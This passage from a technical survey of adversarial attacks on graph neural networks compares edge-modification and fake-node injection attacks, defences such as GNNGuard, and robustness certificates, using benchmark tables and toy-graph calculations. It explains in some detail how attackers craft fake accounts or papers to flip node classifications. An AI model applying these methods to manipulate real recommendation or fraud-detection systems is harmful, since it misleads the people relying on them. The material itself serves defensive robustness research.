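| GraphSAGE, baseline | 16.7 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 34.7 |

SGA did about as much damage here as the best attacks did on the small citation graphs, so a graph's size alone does not protect a model. SGA also damaged GraphSAGE more than the other model tested, although GraphSAGE had resisted attacks best on the small graphs. These figures come from a single data split, so each is based on only 150 attacks.

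SGA's lead over PR-BCD reverses what Geisler and colleagues found in most of their own comparisons. The difference may come from the attacker's knowledge, since PR-BCD had to use a surrogate model here. When the attacker has one target and can make only a few changes, SGA's shortlist of nodes from a single rival class may also work better than a broad random search.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

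The attacks choose edges that make a node's neighborhood look like that of another class. This assumes that neighbors usually share a class, which isn't true in heterophilous graphs. Ngo and colleagues tested two such graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, where nodes are Wikipedia pages and edges are links between them. Squirrel has about 42 edges per page, compared with fewer than two per paper in Cora. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified.

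| Attack | Squirrel, 1 change | Squirrel, 5 changes | Chameleon, 1 change | Chameleon, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 66.8 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| Baseline | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 |
| GOttack | 13.3 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| Nettack | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

For the stronger attacks, the first changed edge does nearly all the damage. One edge among dozens should barely change the average a GCN takes over a node's neighbors, so the predictions must already have been fragile. GCNs often classify nodes in heterophilous graphs poorly, and many of their correct predictions may have small margins.

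Averaged over all the attacks and the undefended models, one change flipped 34.0% of the targets on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the citation graphs. Five changes flipped 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on the citation graphs.

Nettack, the best attack on the citation graphs, almost never succeeded on these heterophilous graphs. GOttack, which scores edges in a similar way, also did badly. Nettack's linear surrogate alone doesn't seem to explain this, because SGA also uses a linear surrogate and flipped half of its targets on Squirrel with one change. Withstanding Nettack on a heterophilous graph is weak evidence that a model is robust, because FGA or PR-BCD may still flip most of its predictions.

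### When the near-random baseline wins

The baseline, which Ngo and colleagues call L¹D-RND, needs no model, labels or gradients. It decides by coin toss whether each change adds or deletes an edge. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most edges. To delete an edge, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the link to the one whose features, summed with those of its own neighbours, give the largest total. It beat a purely random attack in 84% of the settings because it favours hubs and large feature totals.

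On the citation graphs, the baseline was the weakest of the seven attacks on undefended models, and on Cora it flipped about half as many GCN targets as Nettack. It did better in some comparisons. With one change against PNA, for example, it flipped 33.2% of the Cora targets and 39.3% of the CiteSeer targets, compared with 28.5% and 32.8% for Nettack. On Chameleon, it had the best result in 7 of 15 cases against GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE.

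The baseline's most striking results are against defended models. It achieved the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on the citation graphs, and it was the best attack on a defence called GRAND in 26 of 30 cases. GRAND trains a model to give the same answer on many randomly thinned copies of the graph. On Cora, with two changes, Nettack flipped 30.0% of GRAND's targets and the baseline flipped 63.5%. GRAND helped against Nettack but made the model more than twice as vulnerable to the baseline, which requires almost no computation. With five changes, the baseline flipped 72.0% of targets on GRAND, compared with 32.1% on an undefended GCN.

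Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons. Linking the target to a hub disturbs the averaging even if the choice is not optimised, and defences may be so specialised against optimised attacks that they miss simple ones. When Ngo and colleagues split the baseline into add-only and delete-only versions, the add-only version was often the strongest, which supports the first reason. GRAND may be especially exposed to hubs because it can combine information from up to eight hops away, and a hub brings much of the graph within that range.

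### Cutting edges between unlike nodes

Attackers tend to link nodes that have little in common, so a defender can look for such edges and remove them. GNNGuard does this at each layer of the model. It weights each edge based on how similar the two linked nodes' vectors are, and drops edges with very low weights. Because the vectors change from layer to layer, the set of dropped edges could also change abruptly, which would make training unstable. To prevent this, GNNGuard carries over part of each layer's edge weights to the next.

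This was the most effective defence in the benchmark on citation graphs. The table gives Nettack's success rate, in percent, with fixed weights.

| Victim | Cora, 1 change | Cora, 5 | CiteSeer, 1 | CiteSeer, 5 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.6 | 63.7 | 28.1 | 59.7 | 33.7 | 58.7 |
| GNNGuard | 6.8 | 25.1 | 4.7 | 20.5 | 2.9 | 15.9 |

An older defence, GCN-Jaccard, runs once, before training, and removes edges between papers with few words in common. Averaged over all attacks and over evasion and poisoning, five changes flipped 50.9% of targets with GCN-Jaccard, compared with 17.6% with GNNGuard.

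Both methods assume homophily. On Chameleon, where linked pages are usually dissimilar, GNNGuard removed every edge in the graph. No attack flipped any prediction at any budget, because the model no longer used the edges that the attacker was changing. On Squirrel, four of the attacks had the same average success rate, 35.7%, whether they made one change or five. Since the additional changes made no difference, the attacks probably did not cause these misclassifications.

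The zero on Chameleon reflects the same kind of robustness as the model by Gosch and colleagues that learned to ignore edges. The benchmark counts only targets that the victim classified correctly before the attack, so its success rates do not show how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean data. Ignoring edges may reduce accuracy only slightly on Chameleon, but it would reduce it a great deal on ogbn-arxiv, where citations add about sixteen points.

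### Attackers who know about the defence

In the benchmark, the attackers plan their changes against an ordinary GCN and do not know that the victim filters edges. The toy graph shows why this can matter. Suppose the defence keeps an edge only if its two nodes share at least one word. The target keeps its edge to n1 because they share word 1, but loses its edges to n2 and n3, even though n2 is in the target's own class. The target's margin rises from 0.5 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Adding an edge to d, the best flip without the defence, now has no effect because d and the target share no words.

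An attacker who knows the rule looks for nodes that pass the filter and push the prediction towards the wrong class. A node with words 1, 3 and 4 does both, since it shares word 1 with the target and has a score of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the attacker deletes the edge to n1 and adds edges to two such nodes, the margin becomes (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33 and the prediction flips. With the defence, the attack needs three edge flips instead of two. An attacker who does not know the rule could add any number of edges to nodes like d without flipping the prediction.

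An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues built one for each of seven popular defences, including GNNGuard. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended model, or only slightly more. Earlier evaluations had made them look better because almost all used non-adaptive attacks. The altered graphs from this work can also be used to rule out weak new defences, but a defence that passes this test could still fail against an attack designed for it.

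Ngo and colleagues cite this warning but leave fully adaptive attacks out of their study because, they argue, neither side normally knows the other's model. They did compare an adaptive PR-BCD with the surrogate-based version on two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found only marginal differences. That is weak evidence that the defences hold. A good adaptive attack should never do worse than a surrogate-based one, since an attacker who can see the victim model could always use the surrogate's changes too. But on Cora, with two changes, the adaptive version flipped 49.3% of RobustGCN's targets and the surrogate-based version flipped 58.0%.

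GNNGuard's low rates are therefore best read as its performance against an attacker who does not know it is in use. An attacker who can query the system repeatedly may discover the defense by noticing that links to very different accounts never have any effect.

### Certificates for additions and deletions

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can flip a prediction, which a failed attack cannot show. Ngo and colleagues leave certificates out of their benchmark because there is no way to compute them for most of the defences they test. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) sets separate limits for added and deleted edges. Its method classifies the target on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. It makes each copy by deleting existing edges with one probability and adding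 missing edges with a much smaller one. Cora has hundreds of unlinked pairs for every edge, so using the same probability for both would leave the real edges far outnumbered by added ones.

This choice makes deletions much easier to certify than additions, which are the more damaging kind of edge change. Suppose each copy drops an existing edge with probability 0.4 and adds a missing one with probability 0.001. If the attacker adds an edge, it appears in 60% of the copies of the altered graph but in only 0.1% of the copies of the original, so the original vote contains almost no information about its effect. The correct class is then guaranteed to keep its majority only if it won more than 99.9% of the original votes. For one deleted edge, about 80% is enough, because 40% of the original copies already lacked that edge. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues,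 2021) extends the idea to all nodes at once. An attacker has to choose a single altered graph for all targets, so the number of predictions guaranteed to survive together can be much higher than separate certificates for each node suggest.

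## Inserting fake nodes

The attacks described so far require control over part of the existing graph, such as the words of a paper or the links of an account. In an injection attack, the attacker instead creates new nodes, chooses their features and links them to real nodes, without changing the real nodes' features or the edges between them.

### The enlarged matrices and three limits

If the attacker adds m fake nodes to a graph of N real ones, the model receives

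$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{bmatrix}$$

B has one row per real node and one column per fake node, and records the links between them. C records links among the fake nodes, and $X_{\text{fake}}$ holds their features. The attacker chooses these three blocks but cannot change A or X.

The real edges stay in place, but their influence changes. In a GCN, a new link raises the degree of the real node it touches, which lowers the weight of that node's other edges. If a paper with three links gains a fourth, its original edges lose about 11% of their weight.

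*TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng et al., 2021) limits the attacker to at most b fake nodes with at most d edges each, and caps the size of their feature values. Without this cap, a single fake node with enormous values could dominate any average that includes it. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang et al., 2022) lets each feature take any value between the smallest and largest entries of X. For binary features that range is 0 to 1, so a fake paper could contain the whole vocabulary. To prevent this, *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao et al., 2021) also limits the number of words.

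Even a tight limit on the attack leaves the attacker a huge number of options. In *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) calculate that a fake node with 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can have more than $10^{41}$ different feature vectors, not counting the choice of links.

Zou and colleagues also prove that injection can change some prediction of any model that uses the edges, provided that the order in which the nodes are listed doesn't matter. One way to see this is to take two graphs with the same features but different edges, in which the model gives node i different labels, and join them so that they share only node i. Node i's label in the joined graph must differ from its label in at least one of the original graphs, and an attacker could turn that original into the joined graph by adding nodes. This proves only that an attack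 exists for some node, and the attack may need as many fake nodes as there are real ones.

### Why new accounts are easier to get

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) proposed the first fake-node attack in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*. They argued that changing existing links or profiles on a social network requires logging in to other people's accounts or breaking into the server, while anyone can register new accounts. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that citations are hard to change once a paper is published, but an attacker can publish fake papers that cite it.

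Both examples assume that a new node can link to any real one. On networks where users must accept friend requests, a fake account can only request a link. A fake paper can cite any real paper, but real papers won't cite it back. Its citations affect predictions for the papers it cites only because the usual models ignore the direction of citations.

Wang and colleagues start with fake nodes that have no features or links. At each step, their greedy attack uses the gradient of the loss to choose one link and one word to add. A single budget covers both kinds of addition. Against a single target, they used three fake nodes with about five links each. This left 8% of the Cora targets correctly classified by the standard GCN, compared with 56% when the fake nodes had random words and the attack chose only their links. When the GCN used plain averages instead of degree-dependent weights, 9% remained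 correct with chosen words and 10% with random ones, so choosing the words made almost no difference.

They also attacked 100 papers at once, with fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph and about ten links each. The GCN's accuracy on these papers fell from 81% to 3% on Cora and from 73% to 4% on CiteSeer. This budget is large, since on Cora it allows about 680 links for 100 targets, or nearly seven per target, while the average paper has four links.

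The number of links per fake node matters as well as the number of fake nodes. On CiteSeer, adding fake nodes equal to 1% of the graph left 14% of the targets correctly classified when each fake node had ten links, and 6% when each had 25. Well-connected targets were harder to attack here too. In one run on CiteSeer, 4% of the targets with up to five links were still classified correctly, compared with half of those with 11 to 20 links.

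### Where to attach a fake node and what to put in it

The attacker has to choose the fake node's links and features, and the effect of each choice depends on the other. In a GCN, the links determine how much the fake node's features influence the target. The table gives the weight of the fake node's words in the target's scores when the surrogate is the linearised two-layer GCN and the target has three links, to neighbours that also have three links each.

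| How the attacker links the fake node | Weight of its words |
|---|---|
| to the target only | 0.221 |
| to one neighbour of the target only | 0.071 |
| to the target and 99 other papers | 0.009 |

For comparison, the target's own words have a weight of 0.29 after the fake node joins, so a fake node with a single link to the target counts for about three quarters as much as the target itself. Linking it to 99 other papers as well lets the attacker use fewer fake nodes, but makes its words 24 times weaker at each target. The attacker can only compensate with larger feature values, so the limit on features matters most in this case. GNNs that take plain averages do not have this dilution, because a neighbour's weight depends only on the target's degree.

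In the toy graph, a fake node with words (0, 0, 1, 1) has a score of −2. If the attacker links it to the target, the margin becomes (2 − 2)/5 = 0, the same as with an edge to d. If the fake node had words (1, 1, 0, 0) instead, the link would raise the margin to 0.8. Linking two fake nodes with words (0, 0, 1, 1) to the target lowers the margin to (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33, which flips the prediction.

If the attacker may use values up to 3, one fake node is enough. The features (0, 0, 3, 3) have a score of −6, and the margin falls to (2 − 6)/5 = −0.8. No real node in the toy graph could have made the margin negative, because none has a score below −2.

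When targets share a fake node, it is harder to choose the node's features and links separately. If the attacker links it to one paper of class A and one of class B, features that push the first towards B make the model more confident that the second belongs to B. With more than two classes, the fake node could push both papers towards a third class, but the same features would have to work on both.

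### Links first, then features: TDGIA and the KDD Cup

In the KDD Cup 2020, hundreds of teams submitted attacks and defences for a citation graph of 659,574 papers, 50,000 of them test papers. Attackers could add up to 500 fake papers with up to 100 links each, which allowed 50,000 new links, or an average of one per test paper. The fake papers' feature values had to lie between −1 and 1, a narrower range than the real features had. Attackers had the graph and the labels of the training and validation papers, but no access to the test labels or the models. The models' weights stayed fixed.

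Zou and colleagues developed TDGIA (Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack) for these rules. It settles the links first and then the features, which keeps the computation manageable on a large graph. To choose links, it gives each test paper v a vulnerability score that depends on the paper's degree $d_v$:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d \cdot d_v}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}$$

The term with $k_1$ is roughly the weight that a GCN would give to a fake neighbour with d links, and the term with $k_2$ is roughly the weight that a model using plain averages would give it. Using both helps because the attacker doesn't know which kind of model it is attacking. With d = 100, a paper with three links scores 3.2 times as high as a paper with 30 links on the GCN term and 10 times as high on the averaging term.

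TDGIA also favours papers that its surrogate model still classifies confidently, to avoid wasting links on papers it has already flipped. It then links a batch of fake nodes to the highest-scoring papers, adjusts the fake nodes' features by gradient descent, and repeats with the next batch.

The feature step needs two numerical adjustments. Zou and colleagues minimise

$$\max\left(r + \ln p_v,\; 0\right)^2$$

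averaged over the targets, where $p_v$ is the probability of the label that the surrogate originally gave to paper v. Like the tanh margin of Geisler and colleagues, this stops rewarding the attack for papers that are already clearly misclassified, here once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$. The other adjustment concerns the limits of −1 and 1. If the attack simply cut off values outside the range, an entry that crossed a limit would have a gradient of zero and stay stuck there. TDGIA passes each entry through a sine function instead, which keeps it in range and lets it move back.

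The most successful contest attacks cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%, but did little against the 12 best contest defences. On those defences, the contest score, an average that gives more weight to the more robust models, was 68.57% without an attack, 64.87% under the best contest attack and 60.49% under TDGIA. TDGIA lowered the score only about half as much when it spread its links evenly over the test papers, as most contestants had done, so much of its advantage comes from picking papers with few links.

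Attackers had good reason to give each fake paper all 100 links the contest allowed, so many defences removed nodes with close to 100 links before classifying the rest. Zou and colleagues therefore gave each fake paper at most 88.

Zheng and colleagues later tested TDGIA on the same graph, with the test papers hidden during training. They dropped the 5% of papers with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, split the rest into three equal groups by number of links, and drew test papers from each group. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten most robust models, nearly all of which use some defence.

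| Test papers | No attack | Random fake nodes | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| few links | 59.12 | 57.55 | 52.44 |
| medium | 67.15 | 66.69 | 65.28 |
| many links | 73.67 | 73.40 | 73.17 |
| all three groups | 66.65 | 65.75 | 60.81 |

TDGIA lowered the models' accuracy by almost seven points on papers with few links and by half a point on papers with many. Over all test papers the drop was 5.8 points, compared with 10.5 points in plain average accuracy against the contest defences. Some of that difference is probably due to two general-purpose defences that Zheng and colleagues added to many of the models. One rescales each node's vector in every layer, and the other trains the model on attacked graphs.

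### Links and features together: G-NIA

Tao and colleagues tested how effective an attack could be with a single fake node and a single link. They first treated the node's features and its link as free variables and optimised them together for each target, using gradients from the attacked model or a surrogate. To make the choice of link differentiable, they replaced it with a softmax over randomly perturbed scores, which comes close to picking one option, and rounded the result at the end.

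With this direct optimisation, the GCN misclassified 100% of the nodes in a sample of Reddit posts, 98.60% in a sample of Amazon products and 94.98% in CiteSeer. These rates include nodes that the GCN got wrong before the attack, about 8% on Reddit and 21% to 22% on the other two graphs. The CiteSeer rate fell to 86.97% when Tao and colleagues limited the fake paper to the average number of words in a real paper, rather than the number in the longest one.

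Optimising from scratch for each target is slow, so they trained a model called G-NIA (Generalizable Node Injection Attack) to produce the attack directly:

1. One network reads the target's vector and the GCN's weights for the target's current class and its strongest rival, and outputs the fake node's features.
2. Another network reads these features together with the vectors of the target and its neighbours, scores each as a place to attach the fake node, and picks the best.
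3. Training adjusts both networks to make the target's classification margin as low as possible.

Because the features feed into the choice of link, the two networks learn to produce features and links that work well together. Once trained, G-NIA attacks nodes it has not seen before, about 500 times as fast as direct optimisation. The table gives the percentage of nodes misclassified after the attacker adds one fake node with one link and, for CiteSeer, the average number of words. AFGSM is an earlier injection attack that uses an approximate formula for the GCN. In the last two rows, the attacker built the fake nodes with a GCN and used them against two other GNN designs, GAT and APPNP, without access to those models.

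| Attack and victim | Reddit | Products | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, GCN | 8.15 | 21.01 | 22.04 |
| AFGSM, GCN | 68.57 | 85.76 | 84.60 |
| direct optimisation, GCN | 100 | 98.60 | 86.97 |
| G-NIA, GCN | 99.90 | 98.76 | 85.55 |
| G-NIA, GAT unseen | 94.60 | 95.00 | 36.49 |
| G-NIA, APPNP unseen | 99.85 | 99.14 | 28.91 |

The attack transferred almost perfectly on Reddit and the product graph, where features are continuous. On CiteSeer, where binary features mark which words a paper contains, it added only 15 points to GAT's error rate and 9 to APPNP's. An attacker can set every continuous feature to the limit of its range, which overwhelms almost any method of averaging. When the number of words is limited, the attacker has to pick the ones that matter to a particular model, and another model may rely on different words.

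G-NIA could also use one fake node, with more links, to attack three targets at once within two hops of each other. It left 92.62% of these targets misclassified on Reddit and 95.42% on the product graph, but only 63.51% on CiteSeer.

### Learning from the model's answers: G2A2C and TIRBA

TDGIA and G-NIA both need gradients, from the victim or from a surrogate. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their attack, G2A2C, sends altered graphs to the victim model and learns from its confidence scores. For each target, it alternates between two kinds of action:

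1. Generate the features of a new fake node from the target's surroundings. For binary features it rounds each value to 0 or 1.
2. Add the node's links one at a time, each chosen from a probability distribution that favours the target's neighbours.

The attack stops when the predicted label changes or the budget runs out. The reward for each new link is the rise in the loss, plus a bonus if the label changes. The loss is measured against the model's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. Creating a fake node brings no reward, because an unlinked node has no effect. A second network predicts the total reward still to come, and an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than predicted.

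Unlike the label-only reward of Dai and colleagues, this reward reflects partial progress. In the toy graph, a fake node with words (0, 0, 1, 0) lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.2, so G2A2C receives a reward even though the label stays the same. G2A2C, as Ju and colleagues describe it, would not work against a system that returns only labels.

Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, argue that G2A2C coordinates its two steps poorly because it finishes the features before it considers any links. Their successor to it, TIRBA, shares information between the part that generates features and the part that chooses links. It also finds the model's second most probable class for the target, averages the features of nodes that appear to belong to that class, and steers the fake node's features towards that average. In their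 ablation, removing this guidance weakened the attack most.

TIRBA always links the fake node to the target. With a budget of one link, it has no other link to choose, so its results in that setting don't measure how well it coordinates links with features. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after an attack inserted one fake node with one link.

| Graph | No attack | Random | TDGIA | G2A2C | PGD on the fake node | TIRBA |
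|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.80 | 23.66 | 28.60 | 33.10 | 47.97 | 63.80 |
| CiteSeer | 31.60 | 37.00 | 41.22 | 53.70 | 58.60 | 73.98 |
| Cora-ML | 21.50 | 22.83 | 25.84 | 35.21 | 52.38 | 58.93 |
| PubMed | 23.70 | 62.80 | 70.00 | 81.24 | 69.22 | 88.76 |

TIRBA also had the highest rate against the three other models that Lan and Yuan tested. TDGIA looks weak in this test because its strength is spreading many links over many targets, and here there is only one target and one link.

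Two details make the lead harder to interpret. G2A2C rounds binary features, while Lan and Yuan describe no rounding step for TIRBA, whose feature values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the fake papers in Cora have fractional word features, that may explain part of the advantage. On PubMed, a random fake node alone raised the error rate from 23.70% to 62.80%. A node resembling an ordinary abstract should not do so much damage, so the feature limit may have been too loose to test how well each attack chooses its features.

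### One query and no features: PEANUT

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) presents PEA (Perturbation by Eigenvector Alignment), an attack that needs no training, gradients or repeated queries. It queries the model once for its outputs on the clean graph and computes the fake nodes' links directly. The fake nodes have no features.

A node without features can still do harm by relaying other nodes' features. Let S be the normalised matrix that a linearised two-layer GNN uses for averaging, H the matrix of each node's class scores before averaging, and B now the normalised weights of the links between real and fake nodes. If the attacker can add B without disturbing S, the top-left block of the squared matrix becomes $S^2 + BB^\top$, and the scores of the real nodes change by

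$$Z' - Z = BB^{\top}H$$

The entry of $BB^\top$ for nodes u and v measures how strongly v's features reach u through the fake nodes. If the squared weights in $B$ sum to a fixed $\Delta^2$, the change is largest when $B = \Delta\, u_1 q^\top$, where $u_1$ is the top eigenvector of $HH^\top$ and q is any vector of length 1. Every fake node then has the same pattern of links.

The attacker doesn't know H, so PEA uses the model's outputs Z in its place. Kohli and Sikdar justify this with an inequality, but one step treats an upper bound as an equality, so the substitution is a heuristic. In their tests, PEA with Z changed the outputs about as much as the version that knows H.

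The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linearised GCN lost when the number of fake nodes was 1%, 5% or 10% of the real ones.

| Attack | Cora, 1% | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | PubMed, 1% | PubMed, 5% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 1.45 | 16.03 | 29.50 | 0.68 | 5.47 | 7.28 |
| G2A2C | 2.19 | 9.78 | 19.65 | 13.26 | 20.12 | 29.49 |
| random link weights | 0.92 | 33.32 | 56.39 | 7.86 | 29.39 | 38.48 |
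| PEA | 0.73 | 41.58 | 58.74 | 6.33 | 35.54 | 42.12 |

With few fake nodes, PEA is weak. With more, it beats TDGIA and G2A2C by a wide margin, but so do random weights, which suggests that most of the damage comes from the rules and not from the eigenvector. The rules let PEA use fractional links and limit the sum of their squares. On Cora with 5% fake nodes, this budget allows about 625 whole links, or one for every four papers. Because squaring makes small fractions much smaller, the same budget also allows a link of weight 0.04 between every one of the 135 fake nodes and every one of the 2,708 papers. Each paper then gains about 5.6 in total link weight, more than the average paper gets from its four real links.

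A system that accepts only links of weight 0 or 1 would prevent this, and Kohli and Sikdar recommend filtering the input. Even without a filter, GraphSAGE lost only 3.1 points at 5% on Cora, compared with 39 for the GCN, because it divides by the total link weight. But it lost 54.5 points when the fake nodes had random positive features instead of no features.

Kohli and Sikdar also attacked models that make one prediction for a whole graph, which few injection studies have covered. Many of their graphs are molecules, with atoms as nodes, and the model predicts a number such as solubility. Five fake nodes per molecule raised the error from 0.73 to 1.75 on the ZINC dataset and from 1.5 to 8.2 on AQSOL. Random weights did slightly less damage on ZINC (1.61) and more on AQSOL (9.7). For models that classify graphs, a larger budget did not always lower accuracy further, since PEA maximises the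 size of the change regardless of its direction and may strengthen the correct class.

Attacks on molecules are hard to interpret, because an atom cannot be attached by 4% of a bond. Traffic forecasting is a more natural case, since its graphs link road sensors by weights that depend on distance. On the largest of three traffic datasets, PEA raised the mean error from 3.5 to 5.8 at the highest budget. A simpler method, which based link weights on each sensor's degree, raised it to 9.7.

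### Can injection do more harm than modification?

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, inserting at most Δ fake nodes can harm a model at least as much as changing up to Δ edges or features. The theorem applies to a linearised GNN with fixed weights and no defence, and to a graph without isolated nodes. It also assumes that both attackers' budgets are small compared with the size of the graph, and that both attackers find their best possible attack.

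The argument converts a modification attack into an injection attack. For each edge that the modification attacker adds between a target u and another node v, the injection attacker creates a fake node w and links it to both. Nodes u and v each gain one link, as they would from the edge. The injection attacker then picks w's features so that the effect on u's scores is the same. This makes the two attacks equal, but the injection attacker can improve w's features further, while the modification attacker cannot change v's.

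In the toy graph, a single link from the target to a fake node can do at least as much damage as the edge to d. A fake node with features (0, 0, 1, 1) gives the same margin, 0, and one with features (0, 0, 3, 3) lowers it to −0.8. Chen and colleagues also found in experiments that injection consistently did more damage than modification to models without defences.

The translation is exact for one attacked node, but not for the whole graph. Chen and colleagues define the translation as leaving every real node with the same prediction scores as the modification attack, but one set of features for the fake node generally cannot do this. Suppose d has no other neighbours in the toy graph. Adding an edge to the target makes d's average (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. A fake node between them needs a score of −2 to have the right effect on the target, which makes d's average −2 instead. This difference doesn't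 matter to an attacker who only cares about the target, but it might matter to one who wants to mislead many nodes at once.

One fake node and one edge flip may not be comparable units. The theorem counts each as 1, although a fake node adds several links and a whole row of features. Zügner and colleagues add up all changes to features and edges in their budget, and the same sum can be extended to fake nodes. The table compares the two ways of counting in the toy graph.

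| Attack | Margin | Cost in flips or fake nodes | Cost in links and feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| add an edge to d | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| add an edge to d, delete the edge to n1 | −0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| one fake node (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| two fake nodes (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| one fake node (0, 0, 3, 3) | −0.8 | 1 | 7 |

The theorem's result depends on how the budget is counted. By the theorem's count, injection is at least as good as modification at both budgets. If links and feature values count, a modification attacker can flip the prediction with two units, while an injection attacker can add only a fake node with one word, which leaves the margin at 0.2.

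The same caution applies to results on real graphs. On CiteSeer, G-NIA's single fake paper flipped roughly 81% of the papers that the GCN had classified correctly, assuming that the papers it had misclassified stayed misclassified. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, Nettack flipped 28.1% of its CiteSeer targets with one changed edge. The targets and the attackers' knowledge differed, and G-NIA also made a larger change, because it chose every word of an average-length abstract. The number of fake nodes is a fair measure of cost for a spammer who pays for each account and fills in its profile for free, but it leaves out most of the work for someone who must write a plausible paper each time.

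Choosing a fake node's features freely also has a drawback that neither count includes. Chen and colleagues show that as the attacker improves these features in this translated attack, the node becomes less similar to its target, which gives a defender something to look for.

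## Making fake nodes resemble their neighbours

In the toy graph, the most damaging fake node, (0, 0, 3, 3), shares no words with the target. Later attacks give up some damage to make fake nodes look more ordinary.

### Why optimised features move away from the target

Chen and colleagues compare two nodes by cosine similarity, the dot product of their feature vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when two papers share no words. It can fall to −1 only if features can be negative.

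They prove, for a simplified case where a node's features record only its class, that a PGD step on a fake node's features never raises the node's similarity to the target. With three classes, a node of the first class has the features (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a node of the second has (−0.5, 1, −0.5), so their similarity is −0.5.

Suppose the target belongs to the first class and the fake node starts as a copy of a node from the second. Raising the fake node's second or third feature, or lowering its first, makes the target's correct class less probable. If features must stay between −0.5 and 1, the first and second are already at their limits, so the attacker can only raise the third. The fake node ends at (−0.5, 1, 1), and its similarity to the target falls from −0.5 to −0.82. An attacker who instead adds an edge to a real node of the second class can't change that node's features, so the similarity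 stays at −0.5.

The written proof covers only two classes. With two classes, a node of the other class already has a similarity of −1, so it cannot fall further. The decline appears only with three or more classes.

The usual limits on features don't prevent this drift, because they restrict single values but not their combination.

### Homophily at a single node

Homophily usually means the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label. An attacker doesn't have all the labels, so Chen and colleagues define the homophily of node u from features instead:

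$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(X_u, r_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\,X_j$$

Here N(u) is the set of u's neighbours, and $r_u$ is the sum of their features, weighted much as in a GCN. One could also compare the features of the two nodes joined by each edge, but that would ignore the nodes' degrees.

If all neighbours in the toy graph have equal weight, the features of the target's neighbours sum to (1, 1, 1, 0), and the target's homophily is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. Linking the target to the fake node (0, 0, 3, 3) changes the sum to (1, 1, 4, 3) and lowers the homophily to 0.19. On real graphs, Chen and colleagues found that injection created a group of nodes with homophily values far outside the original distribution, while edge changes shifted the distribution only slightly.

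Fake nodes seem to lower homophily because the attacker can choose their features freely. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker can link a graph only to real users from other graphs and can't edit their features. These attacks caused no significant shift towards lower homophily, and for some models homophily rose with the attack budget. No attacked graph had a lower homophily score than those in the training data, so a simple check for low values would not have detected any of the attacks.

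### A defence that deletes edges between unlike nodes

Chen and colleagues use the term homophily defender for any defence that tries to restore the original homophily. Their theorem compares injection with modification when such a defence deletes every edge whose two ends have a similarity of at most $s_G$, the lowest similarity of any edge in the clean graph. It concludes that injection then does no more harm than modification. Its assumptions are:

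- The modification attack only adds edges, and the injection attack replaces each of them with a fake node, as in the translation described earlier.
- The attacker optimises the fake nodes' features with PGD on a linearised GNN, whose training data include at least one node of each class.
- The graph has no isolated nodes, and the budgets are small compared with its size.
- Each node's features record its class and nothing else.

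The proof relies on the falling similarity. A fake node ends up no more similar to the target than the real node it replaces, so a threshold that filters out the added edge also filters out the fake node's edge. Both edges could still pass the threshold, but Chen and colleagues dismiss this case as unlikely, arguing that the attacker would have optimised further.

Read literally, the last assumption makes the result almost trivial. Any two nodes from different classes then have the same similarity, −1/(C − 1) for C classes. If the clean graph has any edges between classes, $s_G$ equals this value, and the defence deletes every edge between classes, including any that a modification attacker would benefit from adding. If the clean graph has no edges between classes, $s_G$ is 1 and the defence deletes every edge. In both cases neither attack reaches the target, so they do equal harm, which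 the theorem allows.

Modification can outperform injection only when node features are less regular, as they are in real graphs. Chen and colleagues argue that deleting edges between nodes with a similarity of 0 or less could remove all the fake nodes' edges but leave some of those added by modification. In their experiments with GNNGuard, which drops edges between unlike nodes, injection did little or no damage, while edge changes still flipped some predictions.

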